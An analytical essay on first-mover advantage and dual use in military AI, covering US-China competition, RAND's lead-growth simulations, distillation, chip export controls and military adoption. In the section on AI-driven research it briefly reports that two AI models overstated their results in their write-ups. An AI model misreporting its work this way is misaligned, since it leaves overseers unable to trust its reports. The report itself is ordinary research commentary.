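# First-mover advantage in military and geopolitical AI, and the dual-use problem

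## What first-mover advantage and dual use mean

A first-mover advantage is the benefit of reaching a capability before rivals do, whether or not it lasts. The phrase comes from business, where it refers to the advantage a firm gains by entering a market first. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the movers are usually states, above all the United States and China. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. AI is a clear case because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find flaws in an enemy's software.

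Many officials and AI executives now accept some version of an argument that joins first-mover advantage and dual use. In its simplest form, the argument is that the first state to build very capable AI will gain an edge over every other state, and that no state can safely let a rival have that edge, so all must hurry. On this view, since civilian AI is also military AI, the companies that make chatbots and coding tools are in the contest too, even if they never meant to work for an army.

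That sounds like one claim. It is really a bundle, and some parts of it are much easier to defend than others.

### Being ahead, gaining from it, and staying out of reach

People who talk about "winning the AI race" often mean only that one country is ahead. The United States is ahead on most counts. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's short analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the US share of the world's AI computing performance at about 75 percent as of May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. It also credits the United States with forty notable AI models in 2024 and China with fifteen. These figures don't measure how much advantage the lead brings.

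A state can be the first to develop a technology and gain very little from it, while other states gain the advantage. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Britain had the best battleship fleet in the world, so its admirals saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a floating airfield instead, which changed naval warfare.

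A state can also gain a large first-mover advantage and then lose it. The United States built and used atomic bombs in 1945, and it was the only state that had them until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

The strongest claim is that an AI leader could get so far in front that rivals could never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the extreme version a name in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The name is "decisive strategic advantage". It means an edge, in technology and in other things, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is whoever holds the edge. In the book that is the leading project to build superintelligence, which might or might not belong to a government. (RAND, a policy research institute, has a purely economic cousin of the term, "decisive economic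 advantage", for a lead that keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.)

Bostrom's standard is very high, and the technology needed to meet it changes over time. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction. A state that can destroy its rivals may still be unable to rule them, particularly if they can do the same to it.

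Being far stronger than an opponent, even permanently, doesn't guarantee the power to dictate terms either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Iraq is the weakest example, since the United States did remove the government it set out to remove. Mateusz's more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a few dozen to a few hundred people with Stone Age technology have driven off every attempt at contact. He concedes that industrial countries have little to gain by forcing contact.

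### Dual use before AI

Nuclear power is the standard example of a dual-use technology. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to a few percent for an ordinary power reactor, and the same kind of centrifuge, run for longer, raises it to the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers want. So a country with a civilian fuel program is already some of the way to a weapon. The three pillars of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons are disarmament, nonproliferation, and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, so its members promise both to support the technology and to contain it.

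Satellite navigation moved in the opposite direction, from military to civilian use. The US Department of Defense built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own troops, ships and aircraft, and drivers, airlines and farmers now rely on the same satellites. Until May 2000, the US government kept the two uses separate by deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate.

AI has fewer obvious dividing lines between civilian and military use than uranium, whose enrichment an inspector can measure, or GPS, whose owner could degrade one signal and keep the other accurate. Export-control law still tries to draw a line with its own definitions of dual use. Horowitz gives the example of image-recognition software, which can tag vacation photos and also pick out objects in drone footage, as the US military wanted it to do in Project Maven. The applications differ, but both depend on identifying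 and labeling images quickly. Horowitz therefore compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, which improve many sectors and take decades to spread through them.

AI also differs from both older examples in who pays for it. Segal puts US government spending on nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The first figure leaves out military research, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the gap is wide enough that private companies set the pace of AI development. The argument therefore extends to the whole industry, because a government that wants the best AI for its armed forces has to care how fast its commercial firms are moving.

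The more fully dual-use AI is, the stronger the case for worrying about the civilian industry and the weaker the case for expecting a lasting military lead. Horowitz noticed this tension early. If the important advances are commercial and military uses stay close to civilian ones, those advances should spread quickly to armed forces around the world, and first-mover advantages will be hard to keep. If the military uses turn out to need specialized defense research, they will be harder to copy and the first mover will gain more.

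### The security dilemma

States can end up in a race that none of them wants. Political scientists explain this with the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950 for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The others arm in response, and the first state takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen without any state being aggressive, as long as governments can't read each other's intentions and defensive weapons look much like offensive ones. Official documents from Washington and Beijing show that each government sees its own buildup as protection and the other's as a threat. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), calls China's defense policy "defensive in nature" and accuses "a certain country", evidently the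 United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". A year earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) warned that China's technological progress could erode deterrence in the Pacific. Dual use makes the dilemma worse, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a new data center will serve civilian or military purposes.

### How the argument entered politics

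The most famous statement of the idea came from Vladimir Putin, who told Russian schoolchildren in a televised lesson on September 1, 2017, that AI is the future of all humankind and that whoever leads in it "will become the ruler of the world". *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reported the remark in *Fortune* within days, and Horowitz's 2018 article opens with it. According to GantNews, Putin then made a less familiar point, that it would be better if no one "pair of hands" held a monopoly, and promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. Even if one doubts the promise, the full remark was partly a warning against the dominance by one country that people now quote it to describe.

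For several years afterwards, American talk of an AI race was vaguer than Putin's line. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, published in 2021, described its mission from Congress as maintaining the country's "advantage" in AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or someone else would move faster. Either statement could refer to ordinary economic competition, and Mateusz calls the race talk of those years ambiguous at the very least.

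Two essays published in 2024 described something close to Bostrom's concept without using his term. In June, *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In October, *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

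In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China, made the idea a formal recommendation. All twelve members voted for the report, which first urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most authors use AGI for AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. The commission also defined it as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Its plan included multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defense supply system, for items the project needed.

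In a chapter on emerging technologies, the commission explained that it expects power to shift toward the country that gets ahead in the most important technologies, above all the ones with "first mover advantages". This argument is thin because the first mover gains from such technologies by definition, and whether AI is one of them is an open question. The journalist Garrison Lovely also pointed out, and Mateusz repeats, that the commission cited no evidence that China's government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If China wasn't, an American crash program intended to win the race might start it.

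Chinese leaders want to lead in AI, and they say so. On April 25, 2025, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports that Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" and set out what China must do to "seize this critical moment and win superiority". An English dispatch a few days later, Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025), uses the phrase "gaining a head start", probably a looser translation of the same words. Most of Xi's speech concerned chips, basic research, industry and education. He also warned of "unprecedented risks" and described AI as a potential "international public good". The speech reads as a plan to catch up and then lead, not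 as a bid for world domination. The military side appears in the five-year plan China adopted in March 2026, which, according to the defense publisher Janes, gives priority to moving the country's armed forces toward "intelligentised" warfare.

American documents are blunter. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declares a race for "global dominance" in AI and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "economic and military benefits". That is the wording in *Noteworthy* (2025), where the Washington think tank CNAS reprints the plan with its researchers' comments; the government's own *AI Action Plan* web page has "security" in place of "military". On January 9, 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy ordering its components to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The secretary wrote in it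 that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that this race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". Both parts of the argument, the rush to be first and the blending of civilian with military AI, are now official American policy.

### The links that must hold

How much has to be true depends on how much someone is claiming. If the claim is only that an early lead in AI brings some military benefit for a while, very little is needed. If the claim is that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, then each of these has to hold:

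1. **The lead lasts.** Advantage is relative, so what counts is the gap between the leader and everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity, or see what was coming and interfere before the leader finished.

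2. **The lead becomes military strength.** A better model is not a better army. Somebody has to turn it into weapons, plans, training and ways of fighting, and Britain's carriers show that the inventor may not be the one who manages it.

3. **The strength overcomes existing deterrents.** The main one is nuclear. A state with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to lose one major city to it. For AI to be decisive, it would have to remove that threat of retaliation.

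Even taken together, these points wouldn't prove that a state should race. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates tend to treat as one: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the United States could get there soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and that trying is still its best option once rivals react. In public, people mostly argue about the fourth claim and take the other three for granted.

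## What makes a lead in AI grow or shrink

Technological leads usually shrink. Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors because other countries copied the leader and invested until they caught up. Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at RAND, starts with these two cases in the post *Decisive Economic Advantage* and asks what would make AI an exception. Something would have to widen the leader's advantage faster than copying narrows it.

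Whether a lead grows or shrinks matters more than its size. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one country's income is 1.5 times its rival's. If that ratio grows by 50 percent a year, it reaches 100 in about ten years. If it shrinks by 10 percent a year, the lead is gone in about four. With a threefold lead at the start, the growing ratio would reach 100 less than two years sooner. The shrinking ratio would still reach parity, only in about ten years instead of four.

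### Three feedback loops

In the full report behind the post, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), two economic blocs compete, a leader and a follower. The model tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity. Leaving aside a temporary head start for the leader, the gaps change each year as follows:

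- The technology gap changes by λ times its own size, plus β times the deployment gap.
- The deployment gap changes by ρ times the technology gap, less a fade, and less a further penalty if deployment outruns hardware.
- The hardware gap changes by μ times the income gap, less a fade.

The fades represent everything that helps a follower catch up. λ is negative when copying shrinks the lead faster than the lead's own advantages extend it, and positive when those advantages outweigh copying.

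In the research loop, AI speeds up AI research. The loop requires capable models, people who know how to direct them, and computing power for experiments. A leader with better models makes faster progress, which gives it even better models. The loop works if λ is above zero. It stops working if rivals copy results faster than the leader can add to them, or if each new improvement is so much harder to find that the extra research speed makes no difference.

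Sytsma lets λ go as high as 0.5, and much depends on this number. The calculation behind it starts from recent software progress in AI, which is roughly equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a log scale. Automated research might make progress four times as fast, which would add three times 1.4, or 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of this matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of rivals' reach. Multiplying these together gives about 0.53. Earlier studies of what drives AI progress give some support for the half, but the quarter is a guess. There is also a mismatch in the method, because the calculation gives a speed at which the gap grows, while λ is a number that multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

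In the data loop, deployment produces data that improve the models, and better models win more deployment. The loop doesn't require AI to do research. If β and ρ are the strengths of these two effects, the lead grows when β times ρ is larger than the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps fade. If the gaps fade by 15 and 20 percent a year, that product is 0.03, and values of 0.2 for both β and ρ would be enough, because they multiply to 0.04. Nobody has measured β or ρ, so Sytsma tests the full range from 0 to 1 for each.

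Some data are worth much more than others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes finished work, such as code, contracts and reports, from records that help people check its quality. Finished work gives little lasting advantage because AI makes it cheap for everybody to produce. Records of past failures are scarcer, and established firms in complicated or regulated industries have decades of them. On that view, an aircraft maker may own better training data than a chatbot company with a thousand times as many users. Slow adoption can also break the loop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual causes: regulatory approval, liability, reorganization and missing infrastructure, which can delay businesses (and armed forces) however capable the AI is.

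In the hardware loop, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centers, which let it deploy more AI, learn more from it and earn more. A hardware shortage can protect the leader, because the follower can't afford to build the hardware it lacks. The lead grows if β times μ is larger than the technology fade times the difference between the hardware fade and μ.

Here μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. Sytsma's range for μ runs from 0.003, based on today's spending on cloud infrastructure as a share of world output, to 0.1, which represents wartime mobilization. At the low end, even with the most favorable values for everything else, the loop works only if technological leads fade by no more than about 3 percent a year. The loop is therefore mostly relevant to a world that invests far more heavily in AI than ours does now.

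A country that starts behind can also try to run the hardware loop. Yew and Wen report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) that China's best asset for this is electricity, because it is building power plants on an enormous scale, which could help it narrow the gap. But the loop also requires chips, and China is short of them.

### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 combinations over 20 years. Sytsma counted an outcome as extreme if the income gap reached a hundredfold and was still widening. To reach that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower, which no large economy has ever done.

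Roughly 40 to 60 percent of the runs reached it, depending on how long the head start lasted (three months to two years) and how quickly investment responded. About a fifth moved back toward parity. The rest technically diverged, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

The research loop was active in 96 percent of the extreme runs. Another 82 runs became extreme through accumulation alone, 80 through the hardware loop and 2 through the data loop, which was usually limited by a shortage of hardware. According to Sytsma's post, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with the research loop and about 14.5 years without it, though a few runs took as little as three years.

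The 96 percent partly reflects how the model was set up, so it isn't a finding about the real world. Sytsma drew λ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs had a positive λ, meaning a self-feeding lead, by design. The label "intelligence explosion" also covers every positive value, including values so small that the technology gap would take decades to double by itself. It is more informative to compare how often each group ended in a hundredfold gap. More than three-quarters of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λ did, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the roughly 1,500 others. In this model, then, a hundredfold gap depends mainly on whether AI improves AI faster than rivals can copy the results.

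Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader once the income gap was fivefold. The more effective of two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips, slows its research and makes it harder to turn income into data centers. The table shows how often this policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Strength of denial | Runs with the research loop | Runs with accumulation alone |
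|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

Sytsma's post gives only the bottom row, as over 90 percent against 12 percent. The right-hand column rests on eighty-odd runs, and the low numbers on the left follow almost directly from the setup. Even strong denial lowers λ, which can be as high as 0.5, by only 0.06, so in most of those runs the lead keeps reinforcing itself. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial that began while the gap was small prevented about a quarter of the research-loop cases. In all of these tests the follower denies technology to the leader. With American export controls, the leader denies technology to the follower, so the table can't be used to predict how well they will work.

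The model has other limits. It includes only two blocs, so no third country can sell the follower chips or form an alliance with it. It measures income, not military power, and Sytsma takes no position on whether income would turn into military power. It assumes that AI can do any job a person can, and that companies can rely on it. It also assumes that the follower catches up at the same rate however far behind it falls. Sytsma concedes in a footnote that if a wider gap made catching up faster, some leads that grow forever in the model would level off at a very large size.

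### How rivals catch up

A country that is far behind has more to copy, so a wider gap probably speeds up the follower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a simple model in which the follower's speed is its own research plus a fixed share of the remaining gap. In one version, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and copying of all kinds supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. The follower slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to copy. A follower four to eight months behind would therefore need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

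This copying is much faster than in Sytsma's simulations, where the technology gap shrinks by at most 30 percent a year. The comparison is loose, since one model covers the capability of AI systems and the other covers technology across a whole economy. The 10.6 percent is also based on assumed catch-up times, not data. But if AI models do spread this quickly, a lead in AI models alone won't last, and the leader would need an advantage in something harder to copy.

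Published research can shrink a lead by giving competitors the same knowledge. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and every competitor was free to use it. Methods also keep getting more efficient, so the same capability takes less computing power each year. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats these efficiency gains as perhaps the most important reason to doubt that a lead will last. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to confirm this in January 2025, when its R1 model appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. But efficiency also helps the leader, because a company with ten times the chips can use the same methods and get further with them.

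Some knowledge isn't in any paper, and people take it with them when they change jobs. Liang Mong-song was a senior researcher at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. He later moved to Samsung and then to SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips.

Stealing a model closes the gap immediately, but only for that model. The thief still needs chips to run it and doesn't necessarily learn how to build the next one. At current levels of security, AI companies can't prevent a state from stealing their models, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which relies on earlier work by Nevo and colleagues.

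Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so rivals don't need to steal them. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months. Späth considers this the main reason that countries without a leading AI company can still get advanced AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. This dynamic could end if companies stopped releasing their weights, or if it became much harder to learn from frontier models.

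### Distillation

Distillation is one way to learn from stronger models. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only ordinary paid access, not the teacher's weights, so distillation is hard to distinguish from heavy use by a legitimate customer.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major driver of China's progress and cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable student model for $600. That figure understates the full cost because it excludes what Meta had already paid to train the Llama model the Stanford team started with. The $600 covered teaching that model to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model.

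On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common in the industry and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026).

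Sources in the same Reuters story disagree about the size of the effect. An unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has a reason to exaggerate the effect, and the developers have a reason to play it down.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers do more than imitate US models. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests. K3 also came third in an independent ranking. A model that merely imitated Fable 5 would have trouble beating it on about a third of the tests. However, Moonshot chose those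 tests, and K3 could have been trained on the outputs of several models.

A better test may be coming. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter commentary from late November, lists three American sources that Chinese companies had depended on: smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. The US government and American AI companies acted against all three that month. If distillation was the main cause of China's progress, and the new barriers hold, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. But because all three measures came at once, it will be hard to tell which one widened the gap.

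### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from nothing to about half a year. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, on the other hand, concluded that the gap "has effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Elbaum gives the same figure for the Arena leaderboard, where the American lead had been 17 percent in 2023. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Two good models will both answer most everyday questions well, so the top models get similar scores. Epoch's index relies on tests with right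 and wrong answers, some of them very hard, so it is the better guide to research, hacking or weapons design, where the hardest problems matter most.

The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the figure for open-weight models gives a more recent hint. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have lagged the frontier by four months since January 2026, which corresponds to 8 points on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier was therefore probably moving faster than usual in early 2026. When it moves faster, the same lag in months means a bigger difference in ability.

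The gap in computing power is much larger. In 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips to Nvidia's 6 million, and its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the differences in volume and performance, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The paper projects that Huawei will stay around four years behind until 2030.

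Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power at a single site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it has there, so they bought satellite photographs and studied the cooling equipment on the roofs. The number and size of the cooling units show how much heat the buildings can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, about 286 megawatts in all, and three were already running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to work out what was probably inside, and estimated that the site held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The H100, released in 2022, is a common unit for comparing computing power.

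This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China. It has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Even at the top of their range, it would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Two data centers can't show how the countries compare overall, but Segal's national totals also show a wide gap, with the American share five times the Chinese share.

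China is years behind in chips but only months behind in models, partly because model quality rises slowly with computing power, so a tenfold advantage in chips produces much less than a tenfold advantage in ability. Much of the computing power behind China's models has also come from American chips. In 2026 Chinese companies are renting foreign cloud capacity equal to about a million H100s, or about twelve times Horinger's computing power, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the *South China Morning Post*. Smuggling adds to this. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China, about five times the capacity of Horinger's AI buildings if both figures count power the same way.

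### What export controls do

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It also restricts exports of the machines for making them, which matters more in the long run. The densest chips require advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Without these machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can't pack transistors as tightly as Taiwan's TSMC can, and Somala and Bye don't expect China to make its own until after 2030. The Chinese company Huawei is trying to compensate with bigger chips, stacked chips and clusters of 8,192 chips. Each helps somewhat, but bigger chips have more defects, and stacking won't reach Huawei's AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to do it.

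In terms of the RAND model, export controls keep the hardware gap from closing, but they don't restrict published research, open-weight models or people changing jobs. Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia chips could also get around the ban legally by renting them in Malaysia.

A rule the Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026, is meant to stop this. It treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies now need a license to rent large amounts of restricted computing power abroad. Foreign data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify the end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule also requires new licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees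 a higher risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. Data centers, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The Associated Press reported that the rule took effect at once, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the department's date as November 19. The later date fits the deadlines better. According to AIAIAI.FYI, shipments already on their way can arrive until December 21, and companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access. Issuing it as an "interim final rule" let the department skip the usual public comments beforehand.

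Early signs suggest that the rule is having an effect. By early December, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. It thinks Chinese companies may move their training back to China and keep using foreign data centers to run finished models. Before the rule, ServerNews reported a forecast that China's rented capacity would nearly triple by the end of 2027, to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s.

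Enforcement has been the weak point of export controls, and not only for technical reasons. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to the company. According to the Associated Press, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and added that he understood both sides. Export controls are less dependable than they look on paper if officials can suspend them to preserve a trade truce.

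Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill to write the restriction on remote access into law. Senators have proposed to track chips after they are sold and to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, home to important makers of chip equipment, to match the American rules.

Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when licenses are available, according to Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026), and the government plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years. If that money eventually produces competitive chips, the controls will have delayed China by several years but also helped create a permanent rival to Nvidia, though Huawei might well have tried to become one anyway. For now, estimates by Somala and Bye suggest that the delay is real and will last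 for most of this decade.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The research loop determines most outcomes in RAND's model, so it matters whether AI can do AI research. Two studies from October 2026 suggest different answers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested research judgment, the skill of knowing which experiment to run next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was given eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every test, ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of the same experimental computing power. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

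In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

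The results are compatible because choosing good experiments for a given task is a different skill from coming up with a new idea unprompted. Most AI research consists of the former, so a large speed-up is possible even if people keep supplying the main ideas. The false write-ups offset some of the time saved, because someone has to check the work. Opinions from inside the companies don't settle the matter, since people's sense of how much AI helps them can differ a good deal from measured gains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* illustrates this problem with work by the evaluation group METR.

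However, neither study measures λ. Faster research widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. If Chinese companies get similar AI researchers four to seven months later, both sides accelerate and the lag in months could stay the same. But each month would then contain more progress. If AI research went ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

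When AI does AI research, the software improvements could get smaller with each step, which *Against racing to AGI* names as a key uncertainty. The experiments also need chips, even if the AI uses them more efficiently. If chips limit research, automated researchers will speed up research most in the country with more computing power, and the large American lead in hardware will start to widen the small one in models.

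## How better AI becomes military strength

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. A lead of a few months can still matter, so The Cipher Brief, a security news site, slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the American lead is "effectively meaningless" in military terms. Suppose two armies each need five years to turn a new model into something they can fight with, and one of them gets the model seven months late. The army that got it first then has an edge for seven months. But if the later army can do the work in four years, it finishes five months ahead.

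### From a model to a force

For better AI to become military strength, someone has to find a military use for it, and a developer has to build and test a system around it. The military has to buy enough of these systems, troops have to learn to use them, and commanders have to change how they organize and fight. A delay in any of these steps can hold up the rest.

Finding a military use for a new technology is harder than it looks in hindsight. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, did much to bring electricity into the US Navy. Yet in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever" (Ding and Dafoe, 2021, *Engines of Power*). That year, the Russian military jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. Other people expected electric rays that would kill whole armies, but these never arrived.

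The Maven Smart System, the software at the center of American targeting today, had an easier start because its first use was obvious. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, so in 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software look through it first. Building a complete system took much longer. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sensors stored their data in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

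Military software also has to run on classified networks and keep working after an enemy cuts the connection. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or field equipment.

General AI models are hard to test because they do many tasks and developers keep changing them. A commander can't assume that a test passed in March still applies to the version released in June. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy nevertheless requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that this could backfire. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

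The next step is for the military to buy the system. In March 2026, nine years after Project Maven began, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a "program of record", a formally approved item in the Pentagon's budget. The delay did less harm than its length suggests, because the Pentagon had been paying for Maven through other contracts, and Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025.

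Troops then have to learn when to trust the system's output. People tend to defer to automated advice, a habit known as automation bias, and a language model can give precise coordinates and fluent reasons even when it is wrong. Militaries also have to keep trained people. Fiske complained in the 1890s that most of the navy's skilled electricians had left for colleges and electrical companies, and AI engineers can make the same choice today.

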